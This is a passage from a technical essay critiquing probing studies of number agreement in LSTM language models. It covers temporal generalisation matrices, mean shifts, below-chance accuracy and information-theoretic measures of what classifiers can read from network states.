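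The size of the dip can be estimated roughly if we assume that the averages in the table covered only the seven timesteps from subject to verb and that accuracy was perfect at both ends. The second layer's memory cell, with an average of 0.91, would then have averaged 0.87 over the five words in between. For the wrong sentences, an average of 0.65 gives 0.51 over those words. The real peaks were lower than 1, so accuracy in the middle would be somewhat higher, but the average for wrong sentences is compatible with very little information about number being readable between the subject and the verb.

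Accuracy can be low in the middle even if the network still retains the number. Giulianelli and colleagues reasoned that the model must retain the number through the dip, apparently in a different form, because it usually gets the verb right. A pooled classifier handles a change of form badly. Suppose a unit is positive for singular at the subject and negative for singular at the next few words. A classifier trained on either stretch alone could use this unit perfectly, but one trained on both would receive contradictory evidence and give the unit a weight near zero. This possibility led them to train a separate classifier for each timestep.

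### Were there attractors in the training set?

The dip at the attractor also depends on the classifiers' training data, and the 2018 paper is inconsistent about what that was. It describes the training set as having no attractor-based constraints, but labels it with a code that it defines as meaning no attractors. A later version by Giulianelli and colleagues corrects the name of the corpus but keeps the code. In her thesis, Hupkes replaced the code with the one for sentences that may or may not contain an attractor. She co-supervised the project and wrote most of the paper, so the thesis is probably right.

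The difference matters because a classifier trained only on sentences without attractors can do well by reading the number of the latest noun. It would then predict "plural" at *cabinets* even if the network still encoded the number of *key* perfectly, so part of the dip would come from the training set. The same mismatch could partly explain why accuracy was lower overall on test sentences with an attractor than on those without.

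If the training sentences did include attractors, this shortcut would work less often, but it would still work in every sentence without one. Either way, it cannot fully explain the results. A classifier that read only the latest noun would be wrong after the attractor in nearly all the test sentences, whereas the second-layer classifiers recovered their accuracy in the sentences that the model got right.

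### Small test sets and an uncertain baseline

With only 50 to 100 sentences in each test set, individual points on the curves are imprecise. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent sentences, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\, 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Near 50%, the margin is about 10 percentage points for 100 sentences and 14 for 50, so a measured accuracy of 60% at one word of the wrong sentences is hard to distinguish from guessing. Near 90%, the margin is 6 to 8 points. The curves also contain 180 points, from ten components, two test sets and nine timesteps, and about nine of these would fall outside their margins by chance.

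The main difference between correct and wrong sentences is larger than its margin of error: with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.62 on 50 sentences each, the difference is 28 points and the margin is about 16. The table's averages are more precise than single points because they combine several test collections. Averaging over timesteps helps less than it would if the vectors were independent, because a classifier that is wrong at one word of a sentence will often be wrong at the next.

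The baseline is also uncertain. Giulianelli and colleagues compared every accuracy with 50%, but they do not report the proportions of singular and plural subjects in their training or test sets. If 68% of the test subjects were singular, as in the whole Wikipedia collection, a classifier that always answered "singular" would match the classifier for the first layer's input gate on correct sentences and beat all ten classifiers on wrong ones. The accuracies also exceeded 50% before the subject had appeared.

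The mixture of singular and plural subjects may even differ between the two test sets, because the model's errors depend on number. *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, reports tests of the same LSTM on sentences built from templates. In sentences like *The athlete beside the tables approves*, the model chose the right verb form in 87.2% of cases with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and in 92.0% of cases with a plural subject and a singular attractor. A test set of its failures on these sentences would be about 62% singular, and a test set of its successes about 49%. When a proper name replaced the attractor, as in *The women near John remember*, the imbalance was reversed, and the model was right in 99.3% of cases with a singular subject but only 68.9% with a plural one.

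A skewed mixture would not explain the gap between correct and wrong sentences in the second layer, because a bias towards "singular" would raise the classifiers' accuracy on a mostly singular set of failures. It does make the lower accuracies ambiguous, since 0.60 could reflect a weak trace of the subject's number or a classifier that has learned which answer is more common.

### Is the number already corrupted at the subject?

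Giulianelli and colleagues found that classifiers trained on single timesteps were less accurate on sentences the language model got wrong than on those it got right, even at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor. They took this to suggest that much of the problem lies in how the model encodes the subject, and in their abstract they claim insight into "when and where number information is corrupted".

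The way the test sets were formed allows another explanation. An LSTM's state at the subject depends only on the words up to that point, so *The key to the cabinets over there* and *The key to the cabinet over there* put the network in the same state at *key*, whatever it predicts later. Any difference between correct and wrong sentences at timestep 0 must therefore come from their opening words.

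The average accuracy at timestep 0 does not distinguish openings that leave the number ambiguous from openings whose number the network encodes badly. The noun *series* has the same form in the singular and the plural, so neither the network nor a classifier can determine the number from *The series*. Sentences with such subjects would collect in the set that the network got wrong and lower the accuracy at timestep 0, although the network had not corrupted any information. Other openings may contain a clearly singular or plural noun that the network encodes badly, which is closer to what Giulianelli and colleagues had in mind.

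Grouping sentences by whether the model's final answer is correct can produce a difference at the subject even when the attractor causes every error. Suppose the model answers correctly only when the signal from the subject is stronger than the pull of the attractor. Let the signal be 1, 2 or 3 and the pull 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, with all nine combinations equally common. The model then fails in three cases: signal 1 with pull 1.5, signal 1 with pull 2.5, and signal 2 with pull 2.5. Without an attractor, it would have answered correctly in all nine. Yet the average signal is 1.33 in the failures and 2.33 in the successes.

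Jumelet's results show how strongly errors can cluster in one kind of sentence. His templates give 18 combinations of construction and number, and the LSTM's accuracy on them ranges from 68.9% to 100%. If each combination had equally many sentences, about 45% of all failures would come from the kind *The women near John remember*. Comparing failures with successes would then largely mean comparing that construction with the others. Wikipedia sentences vary far more than these templates, and most of their structure can still vary when the distance and the position of the attractor are fixed.

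Hupkes later applied the same split to more controlled sentences. She tracked two second-layer units that carry number over long distances, one for singular subjects and one for plural. In template sentences of the form *The boy near the car greets*, the average activations of both units were nearly identical whether the model's answer was right or wrong. In Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, the averages for right and wrong answers differed substantially just before the verb, apparently because of the forget and output gates.

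She concluded that the errors have at least two sources. In some Wikipedia sentences the two units may fail to store or release the number correctly, while in the template sentences they work properly but conflicting information elsewhere in the network overrides them. One would also expect this contrast if the Wikipedia failures contained different constructions from the successes, since a template removes most such differences. But a classifier on the whole state reads 650 units, so it might still find a difference in the template sentences that these two units do not show.

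Hupkes also suggested that the gap in classifier accuracy between sentences the model gets right and sentences it gets wrong is a sign that the classifiers found information the model uses. The gap does show that the classifiers and the model tend to succeed on the same sentences. But an ambiguous subject would cause both to fail, so this correlation could arise even if the model never relies on the direction the classifier found. A cleaner test of where the error starts would compare pairs of sentences with the same opening, where the model gets one right and the other wrong. Their states are identical at the subject, and a researcher could look for the word at which they begin to diverge.

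### What the ranking of components means

The memory cell gave the highest accuracy in both layers and on both test sets, followed by the hidden state and then the gates. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded from the accuracies and the steadiness of the curves that the memory cell and hidden state are the components "most specialised at processing number information".

The ranking is fairly credible. All ten classifiers were scored on the same sentences, so unusually hard sentences would lower all the scores together and affect their order less. The one-point difference between the second layer's memory cell and its hidden state means little. But the difference of four or five points between the memory cell and the gates also appears in the wrong sentences, and it is larger in the first layer, where it reaches seven or eight points on correct sentences.

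The ranking measures how well one type of classifier can read number from each component, which depends partly on the scale of the activations. Gate values lie between 0 and 1, and a unit's gate may stay very close to either limit. If a gate value differs by only 0.02 between singular and plural, a logistic regression needs a weight of 50 to get the same effect as a weight of 1 on a memory cell whose value differs by 1. Common training settings penalise large weights, which puts such a gate at a disadvantage even if it separates singular from plural perfectly.

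The gates of the second layer reached 0.86 to 0.87, which Hupkes called "somewhat surprising, given the function of the gates", so the ranking does not establish that the memory cell and hidden state handle number while the gates do something else. An accuracy of 0.86 on the forget gate could come from a few units whose gates preserve the number of the subject. It could also come from faint traces of number in hundreds of gate values, with no effect on what the network keeps. The classifier's score would be the same in both cases, although the forget gate is essential to agreement in the first and irrelevant in the second.

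### Transfer between components

Giulianelli and colleagues also tested whether different components encode number in the same way. They trained a new classifier for each component using only timestep 4, the word after the attractor (*over* in the sentence about the key), because the classifier trained there had worked best across the other timesteps. They then applied each classifier to the activations of every other component, which is possible because all ten vectors have 650 entries.

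On correct sentences, two of the second layer's components gave the highest accuracies, which Hupkes reports in her thesis:

| Trained on | Tested on memory cell | Tested on hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Memory cell | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Hidden state | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A classifier for one of these components thus works almost as well on the other, and Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their representations are similar. The LSTM's equations make this likely. The hidden state is $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, where $\tanh$ preserves sign and the output gate is always positive, so every unit has the same sign in the hidden state as in the memory cell. A unit with a given classifier weight therefore pushes the classifier's answer in the same direction in both components, though by a different amount.

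The transfer result still provides some information, because the output gate could have blocked transfer. If the output gates of the units that carry number were nearly shut at timestep 4, those units' values in the hidden state would be close to 0, and a classifier trained on the memory cell could detect little number information there. An accuracy of 0.85 indicates that much of the number information reaches the hidden state two timesteps before the verb. Some shut gates could also explain why the memory cell's classifier scores seven points lower on the hidden state than the hidden state's own classifier, while transfer in the other direction lowers accuracy by only one point. With 100 test sentences or fewer, though, seven points correspond to at most seven sentences.

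Poor transfer between other components would be harder to interpret. A unit's forget gate has no fixed relation to the sign of its memory cell. The gate may stay open for both singular and plural, or close for either, so a classifier trained on the cell can fail on the gate even if both encode number. The order of units within each layer is also arbitrary, so a classifier moved from one layer to another would apply its weights to unrelated units.

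On wrong sentences, no component in either layer consistently represented the subject's number at timestep 4, even when a classifier was trained for just that component and that word. Pooling over timesteps therefore cannot be the only reason for the first experiment's low accuracies on these sentences.

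## Training a classifier on one timestep and testing it on another

Giulianelli and colleagues also tested each of their single-timestep classifiers at every other timestep, to find out whether the network changes how it encodes number between the subject and the verb. If a classifier trained on the states at *key* also works on the states at *over*, the network encodes number in a similar way at both words. The resulting table of accuracies is a temporal generalisation matrix.

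### The method in neuroscience

The matrix comes from brain research. King and Dehaene (2014) described it in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* for recordings that track brain activity over time, such as electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG). Researchers had already trained a separate classifier for each moment of such recordings. Plotting the classifiers' accuracy over time shows when they can tell, say, a familiar sound from an unexpected one, but very different processes can produce the same curve. One group of neurons may stay active throughout, or activity may pass along a chain of groups that are each active only briefly.

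Testing across time separates these possibilities. The researcher trains a classifier with weights $w_s$ and constant $b_s$ on the recordings from time $s$, then applies it unchanged to the recordings from time $t$. If $a_{n,t}$ is the activity in trial $n$ at time $t$, and the label $y_n$ is +1 or −1, the entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is

$$A_{s,t} = \text{share of test trials } n \text{ with } \; y_n\,(w_s \cdot a_{n,t} + b_s) > 0.$$

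Each row therefore shows one classifier's accuracy across timesteps. The diagonal, where $s = t$, is the ordinary accuracy curve. King and Dehaene require new trials for every entry, including those off the diagonal, because two moments of the same trial can share accidental features.

They simulated seven kinds of process to show what the matrix would look like for each:

| Process | Appearance of the matrix | Usual reading |
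|---|---|---|
| Isolated | separate patches on the diagonal | unrelated patterns at different times |
| Sustained | a filled square | one stable code |
| Chain | a narrow band along the diagonal | a series of short-lived codes |
| Reactivated | extra patches away from the diagonal | an earlier code returns |
| Oscillating or reversing | patches below chance | the same pattern with its sign reversed |
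| Ramping | higher accuracy on one side of the diagonal | one code that grows stronger |
| Jittered | blurred edges in both directions | a code that starts at varying times |

The sustained, chain and reactivated processes look the same on the diagonal alone. *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* shows the contrast in real recordings from a hearing experiment. Classifiers could detect a deviant sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it began, but each one worked only briefly, which produced a diagonal band. The later response to a rare melody produced a square.

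In the ramping case, the matrix is asymmetric even though the code is the same at both times, because a classifier trained on a clear signal transfers better to a noisy one than the other way round. Asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show that the code has changed. King and Dehaene also advised against scoring by accuracy. A classifier tested at an unfamiliar time may put every trial in the same class, which brings its accuracy down to chance even if the activity still distinguishes the classes. They preferred the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that, for example, a randomly chosen plural case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen singular one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold.

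### The matrix for the memory cell

Giulianelli and colleagues built their matrices from the memory cell of the second layer. In all the training and test sentences, as in the sentence about the key, the subject is at timestep 0, the attractor at timestep 3 and the verb at timestep 6. They mention six sets of activations, but this numbering gives seven timesteps and 49 accuracies per matrix. One matrix covers the correct sentences and another the wrong ones. They put the training timestep in the columns, whereas King and Dehaene put it in the rows.

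In sentences the model got right, classifiers were typically accurate when tested on the timestep they were trained on, with a slight dip at the attractor. Classifiers trained on the subject or the verb transferred poorly to other timesteps. Classifiers trained on any of timesteps 1 to 5 had about the same accuracy throughout that range, and the one trained on timestep 4 had the highest accuracy across the sentence.

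Giulianelli and colleagues inferred from this pattern that the network encodes number in at least two ways: a short-term "surface" encoding, present at and around the subject, and a longer-term "deep" encoding, maintained over the following words. Hupkes repeated this interpretation in her thesis. Good transfer between timesteps 1 and 5 supports a stable encoding, but poor transfer from the subject supports a separate encoding only if nothing else could explain it.

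### A moved code and a shifted mean

A memory cell with two units is enough to show the problem. Let $y$ be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, with both equally common. At an earlier timestep the cell is $(y, 0)$, so only the first unit encodes the subject's number. A classifier trained at that timestep predicts "plural" when the first unit is above zero, and it is always right there.

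Now suppose that the network moves the number to the other unit, so that the cell is $(0, y)$ at a later timestep. The first unit is then 0 for both singular and plural. With a little random noise added, the classifier's accuracy is at chance, 50%.

Suppose instead that the first unit still encodes number but rises by 3 in every sentence, so that the later cell is $(y + 3, 0)$. The unit is now 2 for singular and 4 for plural. Both values are above zero, so the classifier always predicts "plural" and again gets 50%.

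Only the first of these changes is a change of code. When the mean shifts, the number still lies in the same unit, with the same sign and the same distance between singular and plural, and only the classifier's threshold is out of date. To tell the two apart, a researcher can centre the activations, which means subtracting from every vector the average for its timestep:

$$c'_{n,t} = c_{n,t} - \bar{c}_t.$$

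| | Moved code | Shifted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cell, singular and plural | (−1, 0) and (+1, 0) | (−1, 0) and (+1, 0) |
| Later cell, singular and plural | (0, −1) and (0, +1) | (2, 0) and (4, 0) |
| Transfer accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Later average | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Later cell after centring | (0, −1) and (0, +1) | (−1, 0) and (+1, 0) |
| Transfer accuracy after centring | 50% | 100% |

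AUC distinguishes a moved code from a shifted mean without centring. A shift of $m$ in the activations adds the same amount, $w_s \cdot m$, to every score at that timestep, so it cannot change their order. The AUC is 0.5 for the moved code and 1 for the shifted mean. For centring, the averages should come from training sentences with a known mixture of singular and plural. If they came from a small test set that happened to be mostly singular, subtracting them would also remove part of the number signal.

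The LSTM's mean activations probably differ between timesteps. The word at timestep 0 is always a noun, the word at timestep 6 is always a verb, and the word at timestep 1 is often a preposition such as *to*, so any units that respond to part of speech will have a different average at each of these timesteps. A classifier's constant $b_s$ adjusts to the average at the timestep it was trained on, which helps when it is tested on that timestep and may hurt when it is tested on any other. Giulianelli and colleagues scored their classifiers by accuracy and do not report centring the activations, so the poor transfer from the subject and verb could come from a change in how the LSTM encodes the property, a shift in the mean, or both.

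A later experiment on the same LSTM suggests that the mean shifts over the first few words. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) trained a linear classifier on cell activity at the subject and measured its AUC at every timestep. They left out two units that carry number over long distances. Their sentences followed the template *The boy near the cars greets*, always with one singular and one plural noun. AUC stayed relatively high up to the second *the*, two timesteps after the subject, so the direction that separates singular from plural at the subject still separates them at the next two words, at least in these simple sentences. Giulianelli and colleagues could have found poor accuracy at the same words if the mean had shifted but the direction had not. Wikipedia sentences are also more varied than the template,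 which could explain part of the difference between the two results.

Even after centring, a change in the noise can look like a change of code, because the best weights depend on the noise in the activations as well as on the location of the signal. Suppose that at the earlier timestep the cell is $(y + n, n)$, where $n$ is a large random value that both units share. The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise. If the later cell is $(y, m)$, where $m$ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 5, the same subtraction gives $y - m$ and an accuracy of about 58%, even though grammatical number is in the first unit at both timesteps and the averages are zero. Comparing the average plural and singular states would show that the code has not changed, because the difference between them is $(2, 0)$ at both timesteps.

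### An attractor in every sentence

Giulianelli and colleagues gave every sentence the same layout so that each timestep would correspond to the same sentence position throughout, but this also gave the classifiers a shortcut. An attractor by definition has the opposite number from the subject, so in these sentences the number of the noun at timestep 3 determines the label. A classifier trained there could learn to detect a plural noun and predict "singular". It would reach 100% accuracy when tested on the same timestep (the diagonal), even if the LSTM's state no longer encoded the subject's number.

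Accuracy at timestep 3 cannot reveal this shortcut, but the entries away from the diagonal can. The following accuracies are what one would expect from a classifier trained at timestep 3 under three assumptions about what it has learned:

| What the classifier reads | Tested at 0 | Tested at 1 and 2 | Tested at 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored number of the subject | high | high | high |
| The number of the latest noun, inverted | near 0% | near 0% | high |
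| The number of the current word if it is a noun, inverted | near 0% | about 50% | about 50% |

At timesteps 1 and 2 of the *key* sentence, the latest noun is still *key*, so a classifier that inverts the latest noun's number would wrongly predict "plural". High accuracy in these cells is therefore evidence against that shortcut. A classifier trained at timestep 1 or 2 could succeed there by reading the latest noun's number directly, but that rule would fail after *cabinets*, so high accuracy when the classifier is tested at timesteps 3 to 5 is evidence against it too. Training and testing among timesteps 3, 4 and 5 can't rule out the inverting rule, because the latest noun is the same at all three.

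By this test, the shortcut does not explain the stable block. In the sentences the model got right, accuracy stayed about the same in both directions across the attractor, so something must keep the subject's number through timestep 3. The classifiers at timesteps 3 to 5 could still have gained a few points by also using the attractor, because a small loss at timesteps 1 and 2 would fit the paper's description.

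Some sentences also make the encoding look more durable than it is, because another word between the subject and the verb has the same number as the subject. In *The man who likes cats very much is …*, the singular verb *likes* appears at timestep 2. In *The key to the cabinets on Monday is …*, the singular noun *Monday* appears at timestep 5, after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues call such nouns "helpful nouns" and could exclude them from their data, but do not say whether they did so for the matrix.

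The attractor can also make transfer from the subject fail without any change of code. Suppose one unit holds the subject's number throughout the sentence and another always holds the number of the latest noun. Up to timestep 2 the cell is $(y, y)$, and a classifier trained at the subject gives both units equal weight. From timestep 3 the cell is $(y, -y)$, so the two contributions cancel and the classifier drops to chance, although neither unit has changed what it encodes. Centring makes no difference because the averages are already zero. The "surface" and "deep" encodings in the matrix may then be two signals that exist side by side from the start. Training at the subject does not favour the durable signal, since both are correct at that point, but training at timestep 4 does, which may be why the classifier trained there transferred best.

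A classifier trained at timestep 6 can take the number from the verb itself, so it may transfer poorly only because the cell state represents a verb's number differently from a remembered noun's. Training at timestep 5 and testing at timestep 6 is more informative. If accuracy holds up after centring, the stored number is probably still present after the verb, although the LSTM may also have written the verb's number in the same direction.

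### Accuracy below chance

In the sentences that the model got wrong, accuracy on the diagonal was below chance at timesteps 4 and 5. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that after the attractor the states contain "no information anymore". But a classifier with no information would be right about half the time. Accuracy below that requires systematic errors, which the classifier could make only if the states still contained some information.

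The amount can be calculated in the simple case where singular and plural are equally common and the classifier is equally accurate on both. If its accuracy is $p$, its answers carry

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits of information about the subject's number. This formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1 - p$. Accuracies of 30% and 70% both correspond to 0.12 bits, and only 50% gives zero.

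The attractor probably causes these errors, since a classifier that reads *cabinets* instead of *key* is wrong every time. The way the test set was selected makes this more likely. Giulianelli and colleagues tested the classifiers on sentences the model got wrong, but trained them on sentences chosen without regard to the model's answer. The model usually gets Wikipedia sentences right, so the classifiers learned mostly from its successes. A classifier that had found exactly the signal the model uses to choose the verb should score 100% on the model's successes and 0% on its failures. We would therefore expect a good classifier to score below chance on the failures, although a classifier could also fail on the same sentences as the model without reading that signal.

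Accuracy can fall below 50% even if the state holds the attractor's number in only some of the failures. If it held that number in 30% of them and nothing readable in the rest, accuracy would be 35%. But with only 50 to 100 test sentences, accuracy would have to be below roughly 36% to 40% to rule out guessing with much confidence. An uneven mix of singular and plural subjects could also lower accuracy.

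The experiment by Lakretz and colleagues shows the inversion much more clearly. They trained a classifier at the subject without the two long-distance units, and its AUC fell to zero around the second noun. An AUC of zero means that every singular case scored higher than every plural one. The classifier still separated the sentences perfectly, but by the number of *cars* instead of the number of *boy*. This result cannot come from the shortcut in the 2018 training data, because at the subject the network has not yet read the attractor. Classifiers trained on each of the two long-distance units alone kept a high AUC throughout. Together, these results are consistent with one lasting signal and another that follows the latest noun.

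King and Dehaene had already described below-chance transfer in brain recordings. In one experiment they cite, a classifier trained when an image appeared was wrong more often than right when the image disappeared. They left the cause of such reversals as an open question. In a sentence with two nouns, an obvious candidate is the second noun's number. A researcher could test this by training one set of classifiers on the subject's number and another on the second noun's, then making a separate matrix for each. The two nouns would need to agree in number in half the sentences and differ in the other half, so that the subject's number doesn't predict the second noun's. The matrices would then show how long each noun's number lasts.

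*A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects* (2024) offers a precedent for separating the items in a sequence. It applies the method to a network that learns from continuous speech, to study how the network holds several successive speech sounds without confusing them. The researchers made separate matrices for the first, second, third and fourth sound of a word and plotted them together, shifting each by the average duration of the sounds before it.

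### Transfer in current language models

Researchers studying transformers still often train a separate classifier for each step without testing it at the others. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on the language model Llama-2-7B, which carry out tasks in simulated environments by writing one action at a time. To label a step as a success or a failure, they sampled many possible continuations from that step and averaged the final rewards. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new value with known examples, to keep the rate of labelling errors below 10%. For each step and each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word).

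On familiar tasks in ScienceWorld, an environment for school-level science experiments, the probes reached 83% to 100% accuracy at steps 2 to 10. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, they reached 60% to 95%. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 test cases per step. If that is the number, a score of 75% would have a margin of error of about 19 points.

Kaur and colleagues describe the directions they found as "consistent notions of success, failure or reasoning drift". But they tested each probe only on the timestep it was trained on, and unrelated directions at different steps could produce the same accuracies as one stable direction. Applying the probe from step 3 to the activations at step 8 would test the claim directly. This comparison would need care because the tasks still running at step 8 are not a random sample of those running at step 3, and the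 same step can involve searching for an object in one task and washing it in another.

A check that takes less computation is to compare a separate probe for each step with a single probe trained on all steps. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that produces text by refining it over a series of steps. At the final step, the shared probe did at least as well as the probe trained on that step alone, with accuracies of 60.2% and 58.6% for part of speech and 15.5% and 14.6% for token identity. However, the shared probe also has more training data, which could hide a modest change in how the model encodes these properties from step to step.

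The matrix works for layers too. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes at different layers to predict how strongly a model prefers one thing over another, and tested each probe at every other layer. Probes from late layers transferred well to each other, but probes from early layers did poorly on late activations and vice versa. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured preferences. A constant shift in the activations cannot change that correlation, so a shifted mean cannot explain the failures. The paper also compared the probes' weights and found the same division into early and late layers.

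Transfer between two versions of a model can depend on position as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes on information about a text's authorship and moved them between versions of language models from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Within the text, the probes transferred with little loss. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, post-training had reorganised the information and, in four of six model families, made it harder to decode on at least one collection of texts.

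The closest current parallel to the LSTM's below-chance accuracies comes from long conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a logistic regression on Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. The training questions were on general matters and came without a preceding conversation, or after a short prompt that told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the classifier at later and later points of a conversation. For each question $q$ they compared its score $\phi$ for the factual answer $a^+$ and the non-factual answer $a^-$, and added up the differences:

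$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big].$$

This margin gives the same protection as centring, because a shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. The margin stayed positive throughout for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, so the classifier rated the non-factual answers to those questions as more factual. In one conversation, the model played a spiritual being and made claims about chakras. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% without the conversation to 0% after it, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

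When the margin is negative, the direction still separates the two answers, but in reverse order, so the information has not been lost, as with the LSTM's failures. Lampinen and colleagues think the reversal reflects the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A science-fiction story in the context had much less effect than a conversation. They had included the opposite-answer prompts in training to find a direction that represents factuality and not just the expected answer, but the reversals still occurred. The direction's meaning may have changed during the conversation, or the direction may always have represented something that matches the facts only in ordinary contexts.

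## What it means in theory that a property can be read from a gate

In sentences the model got right, classifiers read the subject's number from the second layer's gates almost as well as from its memory cell. This is not strong evidence that the gates are involved in agreement, because the LSTM's equations show that a gate can carry number without being involved. Information theory also limits what a classifier's accuracy can show about any component.

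### No more information than the words

Researchers often describe probing as a way to find out how much information a representation contains about a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took this description literally and used the standard measure, mutual information. For the subject's number $Y$ and the LSTM's whole state $s_t$ after timestep $t$, it is

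$$I(Y; s_t) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid s_t).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about number before the state is known, and it equals one bit if singular and plural are equally common. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid s_t)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known.

The LSTM computes its state from the words it has read and nothing else. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, computation cannot add information, so

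$$I(Y; s_t) \le I(Y; \text{words up to } t).$$

Pimentel and colleagues showed that for the transformer BERT the two sides are equal if no two sentences produce the same vectors. The sentence can then in principle be recovered from its vectors, so no information is lost. They consider this assumption mild, because two vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly.

The same argument applies to an LSTM, trained or not. The words *The key to the cabinets* determine the subject's number, so if different word sequences always produce different states, the state after these words contains the full bit of information about number. Reading more words cannot reduce the information the sequence gives about number, so the information in the state never decreases between the subject and the verb. The dip in accuracy at the attractor would then mean only that number is harder to extract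 there.

Pimentel and colleagues deliberately ignore the limited precision of real networks. Suppose a unit holds +1 or −1 and the network halves it at every step. After 30 steps its magnitude is about one billionth, but in exact arithmetic its sign still shows which value it started with. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a value near 1 to the unit would round away the difference between the two cases.

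A classifier provides only a lower bound on mutual information. If its average cross-entropy is $H_q(Y \mid s_t)$, then

$$I(Y; s_t) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid s_t),$$

and a better classifier brings the bound closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended the best-performing classifier, however complex, against the usual preference for simple ones. But they also pointed out that a perfect classifier would extract whatever the sentence contains, so its score would describe the language and not the representation. They suggested that researchers study ease of extraction instead, without proposing a measure of it.

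Their experiments show how far real classifiers are from perfect. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as its fastText vector, which is the same in every context. Yet in six of eleven languages, deep classifiers extracted slightly less from BERT than from fastText. In Turkish the shortfall was 0.13 bits, even though the researchers trained 50 classifiers for each estimate and kept the best.

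### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader's abilities. Their starting point was an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text but is useless to anyone who cannot break the code. They restrict the reader to a set of permitted classifiers, the predictive family, written here as $\mathcal{F}$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

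$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Y \mid X)\big].$$

The usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is the improvement over a classifier that ignores $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X).$$

This quantity equals mutual information if the family contains every possible function, but measures only what a linear classifier can extract if the family is limited to logistic regressions.

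The subtraction also corrects for unequal label frequencies. When 68% of subjects are singular, $H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y)$ is 0.90 bits. A classifier that always gives "singular" a probability of 0.68 leaves the uncertainty at 0.90 bits, so it has extracted no information, even though it is right 68% of the time.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. The network in the earlier example marks singular by giving two units the same sign and plural by giving them opposite signs. If all four sign patterns are equally common, the linear usable information is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, where a highly non-linear code has high total information but low usable information. If the network multiplies the two units and stores the product in a third, a logistic regression can extract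 the whole bit. An LSTM multiplies vectors at every step, so the number of the subject can become easier or harder to read as the sentence goes on.

Estimating usable information requires data. Xu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, an estimate from $N$ independent examples differs from the true value by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2 \log (1/\delta)}{N}},$$

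where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ grows with the flexibility of the family and $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities. For 1,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and probabilities of at least 0.01, the second term alone is about one bit, as much as number could carry in total. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors are much smaller.

### What a component adds to a baseline

A high score for a component may reflect information that is just as easy to get elsewhere, for example from the current word. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information to measure what a representation $X$ adds to a baseline $B$:

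$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid B, X).$$

In practice, the researcher trains one classifier on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together. The difference between their scores is the estimate.

The more common method is to train a classifier on the representation alone and subtract the baseline's score. The result is misleading when the representation and the baseline contain different parts of the answer. Suppose a network's state records part of speech only for ambiguous words such as *love*. Most words are unambiguous, so a classifier trained on the state would score lower than one trained on the word's identity, even though the state supplies the information that the word's identity lacks.

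Hewitt and colleagues compared the methods on ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers on top of a layer of context-free word vectors. With the common method, the first LSTM layer provided 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond the word vectors, and the second provided 0.16. With the conditional method, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the two layers therefore came from information already available in the word vectors.

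For number agreement, the vector of the current word would be a suitable baseline. At the verb, *is* or *are* already marks number, so no component could add anything and the peak in accuracy there would disappear. The word *over* is not marked for number, so anything a component added at that timestep would have to come from earlier words.

### The forget gate before its sigmoid

For a gate, the natural baseline is the pair of vectors from which the network computes it. Before the logistic function, or sigmoid, the forget gate is

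$$z_t = W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f.$$

A linear classifier with weights $w$ on $z_t$ computes

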